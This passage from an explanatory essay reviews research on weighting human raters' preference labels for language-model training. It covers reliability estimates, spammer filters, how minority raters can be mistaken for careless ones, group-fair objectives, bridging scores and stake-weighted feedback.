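c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

where p is the probability, according to the current model, that the rater chose the better answer, and c is the revised probability that the label is right. Suppose the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance. If the rater's η is 0.95, c is 0.68 and training still mostly follows the label. If η is 0.8, c is 0.31 and training mostly pushes the other way. After each batch, the rater's η moves a tenth of the way toward the average c of their labels in that batch. This extends the Dawid-Skene method by giving the language model a say in which answers are right.

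Huang and colleagues estimate the raters' error rates before training. They use these rates to infer the most likely label for each comparison, drop tied comparisons, and apply their agreement-based weights to the rest. Their baseline gives every rater an equal vote.

Both groups used MultiPref, a public dataset with identifiers for 227 raters. They measured success with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table shows win rates for models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

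| Test | Ordinary DPO | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

Huang and colleagues also tried two other training methods, a second dataset and a second benchmark. Of their 36 scores, 32 rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and the other four fell by about a point at most. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that seems sensitive to ambiguous labels. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, reliability estimates raised a SimPO-trained Llama model's win rate from 12% to 26% before correction for length. The same model had won 32% before any preference training, so by this measure training on that data made it worse even with the reliability estimates.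 After correction for length, the trained model had a higher win rate than the untrained one, 40% compared with 30%.

### How much of the gain comes from knowing the raters

Cao and colleagues report their largest improvement, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a dataset with no rater identifiers. They treated all the labels as the work of one person, so the method could discount individual labels but couldn't favour good raters. With the other settings they tried, the gain was between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

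HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters either. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one rater, which gave them six "raters", each of whom may be several people. Eight of their 15 significant gains came from this dataset. They point out that scores differ consistently between the six positions, so a label's position may carry some information about who gave it.

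Some of the improvement on MultiPref probably came from throwing out doubtful comparisons. Equal voting produced ties on 12% of comparisons and the reliability estimates produced ties on 29%, and Huang and colleagues left all ties out of training. They also tested a simpler filter that dropped the comparisons raters said they were least confident about. This filter gave about half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests (1.5 of 2.9 points), but less than a fifth on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Removing the reliability estimates and keeping only the weights for agreement eliminated nearly all of the improvement, so the estimates contributed something on this dataset, where the raters were real people.

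*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tests how well a method can work without any information about the raters. The method lowers a comparison's weight only if the model clearly disagrees with the label. The researchers took 19,852 comparisons, reversed some of the labels at random, and compared models trained on the altered data with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means that a model is as good as the one trained on the original labels.

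| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Weighted comparisons | PLC-DPO, a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Both methods beat ordinary DPO without reliably finding the reversed labels. At most half of the labels that the weighting method flagged had been reversed, and it missed about 70% of the reversed labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over good and bad labels and did just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels, so trusting every label a little less may improve training regardless of who supplied the labels.

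A single label gives little evidence of whether it is genuine or reversed. Suppose both are equally likely beforehand, and someone judging the label knows the true reward gap between the two answers. The paper proves that their lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^gap). That rate is 27% for a gap of 1 and falls to 1% only when the gap reaches about 4.6, and raters rarely need help with answers that far apart. This is the best argument for keeping rater identifiers, because a person's reliability can be estimated from hundreds of labels even when no single label is informative.

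All of these scores come from AI judges or reward models. A method that corrects labels toward a language model's existing preferences could score better with an AI judge without representing the human raters any better. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a second AI judge and got similar gains, but both judges may favor the same kinds of responses.

### Tests with known answers

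Shejole and colleagues avoided AI judges by using comparisons with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people looked older, and the researchers knew everyone's age. A standard Bradley-Terry fit that counted all workers equally put 79.0% of pairs in the right order. Estimating each worker's reliability raised this to 79.2%. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages was harder to read, it raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%, and an older reliability method reached 70.0%.

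The first gain is tiny partly because the dataset's makers had already removed poor workers by testing them on pairs with a large age difference. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the pool, the ordinary fit became much less accurate and the reliability methods did best. In other simulations, reliability methods lost some accuracy when each worker had made too few comparisons. These methods are a useful safeguard against spammers for an open thumbs-up button, but add little for a vendor that has already tested its annotators.

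They are also weaker against mistakes that many raters share. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes a simulation in which 10% to 40% of labels were wrong. When the errors were random, its method reduced the overall error in the estimated preferences by 40% compared with ordinary fitting. When the errors followed an irrelevant feature of the answers, as they would if raters were choosing by length, the reduction was 21%. Much of that reduction came from estimating the strength of the preferences more accurately. The error in their direction, which determines which answers the model is pushed toward, hardly changed (0.57 against 0.59, compared with 0.15 for correct labels).

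### Filters that remove the wrong people

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) argues that traditional quality control works less well on preference data, and aims to motivate annotators to do better work instead of correcting their labels afterwards. Developers without test questions often remove the raters who agree least with the others.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such filters remove the right people. Only two of the 22 datasets they looked at had kept the spammers' answers and had several people answer each question. One contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 annotators, including 19 known spammers. The other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, about their experiences of the work. The researchers scored everyone with three standard methods and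 removed the lowest scorers.

On the survey, no filter classified people as spammers or genuine raters more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so at every cut-off at least half the people removed were genuine. On the safety ratings, two of the three methods did better than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they worked best at 2–4%. Beyond about 5%, all three methods moved the average rating away from the genuine raters' average.

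These filters work best on people who click at random, but most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the others quite often, so the filters are more likely to remove, by mistake, a thoughtful person whose unusual opinions lead them to agree less.

### When a minority looks like a careless rater

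*The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes this objection to reliability scores in general. It argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minorities, and that projects aiming for high agreement achieve it by removing the people who disagree.

Suppose 90 raters belong to a majority and 10 to a minority. The two groups want the same answer on half of the comparisons and opposite answers on the rest, and each rater has a 90% chance of picking the answer they prefer. Two members of the same group agree on 82% of comparisons. Members of different groups agree on 82% of the comparisons where their groups want the same answer and 18% of the others, or 50% overall. Someone who tosses a coin also agrees with everybody 50% of the time. A method that compares each rater with the majority therefore can't distinguish a careful minority rater from one who isn't reading the answers.

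The formula used by Cao and colleagues would make this mistake if the model had learned the majority's preferences. Minority raters would match the model's estimate of the right answer half the time, so their η would settle near 0.5. At that value c equals p, and their labels no longer move the model. The minority would lose its influence even on questions where the two groups agree.

Huang and colleagues reply that their estimated "true preference" is meant as a sensible summary of conflicting labels, not an objectively correct answer, but training still uses it as the target. They also found that the raters with the lowest scores had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so the method could give occasional raters less weight simply because it has little data on them.

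A better reply is to check whether the dissenters agree with one another. In the example, minority raters agree with each other 82% of the time, while coin-tossers agree with other raters, including other coin-tossers, only as often as chance predicts. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses this difference. It calculates how strongly each pair of raters' votes move together and weights the raters by the main pattern in those figures (the lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix). The same weights can reveal a group that consistently disagrees with the majority.

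The researchers tested weighted voting with simulated raters, most of whom had error rates of 15–40%, who judged how well simulated robots walked and ran. In most cases, robots trained on the weighted votes did better than robots trained on a majority vote or on any one rater's choices. The advantage was greatest when raters differed widely in accuracy. The researchers describe the results as preliminary, and they assume that more than half of the crowd wants the same thing.

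This weighting method was originally used to find cartels, small groups trying to push a result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same signal to find minorities worth listening to. The votes alone can't show which kind of group a developer has found, or whether its members are all copying the same chatbot. Test questions can help identify raters who answer at random, because they fail them, while people with unusual tastes should still be able to spot a wrong sum or an invented quotation. A cartel or a group using a good chatbot would pass too, so the developer would also have to look at what the group is voting for.

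*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters by how much they agree with each other and modelling each group's view, without forcing the groups into one answer. This suits tasks such as recognising emotions or hate speech, where even careful raters often disagree. It wouldn't suit arithmetic, where each question has one correct answer even if a group of raters consistently gives another.

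### Ratings with more than two levels

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, predict the whole spread of opinion in a population, so they don't treat dissent as error. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict those of the other 19.

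The baseline was a plain average, adjusted toward the typical pattern of answers to keep small samples from giving extreme results. The alternative was a neural network that learned from other questions how each person's answers related to everybody else's. For example, if someone almost never gives a positive score, a +1 from that person suggests most people will be enthusiastic, but a plain average treats it like any other +1. The table shows how many fewer raters the network needed to match the average.

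| Scale | Predicting the full spread of opinion | Predicting which side people favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | About 6% fewer (17 instead of 18) | Not reported |
| 5 points | 44% fewer | 29% fewer |
| 11 points | 54% fewer | 36% fewer |

The second column is closer to what a reward model needs. When ratings have only two levels, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, a plain average uses nearly all the information in them, so other weighting rules have little more to extract. But many developers collect more detailed ratings and then discard the detail. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, could express four strengths of preference for either answer, but the company used only which answer they preferred when it trained its reward model.

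The network needs a second group of raters to learn from, which offsets part of the reduction in ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and 20 ratings of each. The network would need only 14 ratings per item, plus 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000 instead of 200,000, or 20% fewer. In the experiment, though, every worker answered every question, while annotators for an AI company each see a small part of the data. The researchers don't know how much of the advantage would remain with such incomplete data, or whether it would be as large for comparisons of chatbot answers.

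### Averages, worst-off groups and bridging

A developer who knows how opinions are spread must still choose which answer to train toward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on a crowd whose majority wanted a particular target and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model still rewarded safe behaviour more than unsafe behaviour, because everyone wanted safety, but it rewarded reaching the majority's target too much. The choice of weighting rule therefore matters most where groups want different things.

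Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They sort raters into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This rule can produce a different model than bridging would, though the two can sound alike.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and a chatbot has to answer two questions. Each question has three possible answers. The first is worth 1 to the large group and 0 to the small one, the second has these values reversed, and the third is a compromise worth 0.4 to both.

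| Rule | What the chatbot does | Large group's average | Small group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all raters | Gives the large group's favourite both times | 1.0 | 0 |
| Help the worst-off group | Gives each group its favourite once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict bridging | Gives the compromise both times | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The worst-off rule measures each group's satisfaction with the model as a whole, so a group can lose on one question and make up for it on another. Strict bridging scores each answer by the lower of the two groups' scores and never allows an answer that one group hates. In this case, both groups would be better off with the worst-off rule. Bridging makes more sense if a single bad answer can do lasting harm, for example by convincing a group that the chatbot is biased against it.

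Averaging gives the highest satisfaction per person here, 0.8 against 0.5 for the worst-off rule. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised minority groups' win rates by over 33% compared with ordinary RLHF without hurting majorities. That is possible if some answers suit both groups well, but such answers may not exist, as in this example. The worst-off rule also depends heavily on how the developer defines a group. If a handful of people who dislike everything counted as a group, the rule would optimize the model for them alone.

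Small groups also create a statistical problem, because a separate reward model for 1% of the raters has very little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data. In a test on film reviews, it raised the average score for a 1% minority by 16.5% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. As the minority shrank from 20% of the raters to 1%, its score fell by 12% under MaxMin-RLHF and by less than 6% under the new method. On school maths problems with a 5% minority, the minority's win rate rose from about 5% to 25%, which is still low. All these gains are over MaxMin-RLHF, so they don't show how much better the method is than equal weighting.

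*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) compares ordinary RLHF, which uses a single averaged reward, with learning a separate reward for each group. With the averaged reward, the trained model matched the majority group's preferences 56.2% of the time and those of two minority groups 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. Separate rewards raised the minorities to 68.8% and 73.1% and the majority to about 63.5%. The paper describes this as cutting the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the majority is now the worst served. Every group gained because the groups no longer had to share one reward. A developer who wants a single model for all users would still have to decide how to combine those rewards.

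### Community feedback as a reward

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) also proposes using bridging scores directly as a reward. Developers would use contributors' ratings of AI-written notes to train the next generation of AI note writers. The paper is mainly a proposal with open research questions, so it doesn't show how a model trained this way would behave.

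*Supernotes* (De and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler version, which uses the bridging score to select texts but not to change the model that writes them. A language model reads the notes proposed for a post and writes many new versions. A second model, trained on millions of past Community Notes ratings, predicts how a varied group of contributors would rate each version, and the system picks the one with the broadest expected support. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen text to the best existing note about three quarters of the time.

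That result shows that people liked the notes, not that the notes were more accurate. The study also didn't compare the bridging score with an ordinary average on the same drafts, so some of the benefit may have come from a language model combining several notes into one clear text. But participants also found the selected notes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries, which suggests that selection did help.

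A bridging score's weaknesses would matter more in training than in choosing among a few drafts. Suppose two equally large groups judge answers to a factual question. The correct answer satisfies 90% of one group but only 30% of the other, because it contradicts something many people in the second group believe. A vague answer satisfies 60% of both. An ordinary average gives both answers 0.60. Strict bridging uses the score from the less satisfied group, so the correct answer gets 0.30 and the vague one 0.60. After thousands of such comparisons, a model would learn to be vague whenever a fact is unpopular with one group.

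Li and colleagues warn of a related danger, that polished but misleading notes could win approval if what raters find helpful isn't quite what is accurate. In the forum essay *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, the author, who claims no expertise in AI, worries that community feedback would teach models to treat popularity as truth. The essay suggests rewarding a model for pointing out that a claim is disputed and for presenting the other side fairly, but not for taking the popular side. Such a reward would still have to exclude disputes in which one side is plainly wrong, or the model would learn to present settled facts as open questions.

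For questions with a correct answer, a developer could check the facts first and apply bridging only to the answers that pass. The bridging score would then be used to choose between different wordings of the truth, where appealing to both sides is an advantage. If bridging came first, it might remove the correct answer. Checking facts first wouldn't work for political questions that have no agreed answer, but bridging is easier to justify as the standard for those questions.

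### What a trial of token weights would have to show

The gains in these experiments came from estimating reliability, separating groups or discarding doubtful labels. None came from weighting raters by their money. Bittensor does weight judgments of AI work by stake, but no one can tell from its records whether the weights help.

In a fair trial, token holders would compare answers. Researchers would combine the same ratings twice, once weighted by stake and once weighted equally, and check both results against the judgments of experts who hold no tokens. To test the claim that token holders try harder, they would also need raters who hold no tokens but do the same work for ordinary pay.

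On Bittensor, the richest 1% of validators in a typical subnet hold 66% of the validators' stake. If tokens were that concentrated in a pool of 227 raters, the size of MultiPref's, stake weighting would give two people about 33% of the weight each. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors, the pool would then be less accurate than five equally weighted raters. For stake weighting to match equal weighting, the two largest holders' typical errors would have to be about seven and a half times smaller than everyone else's.
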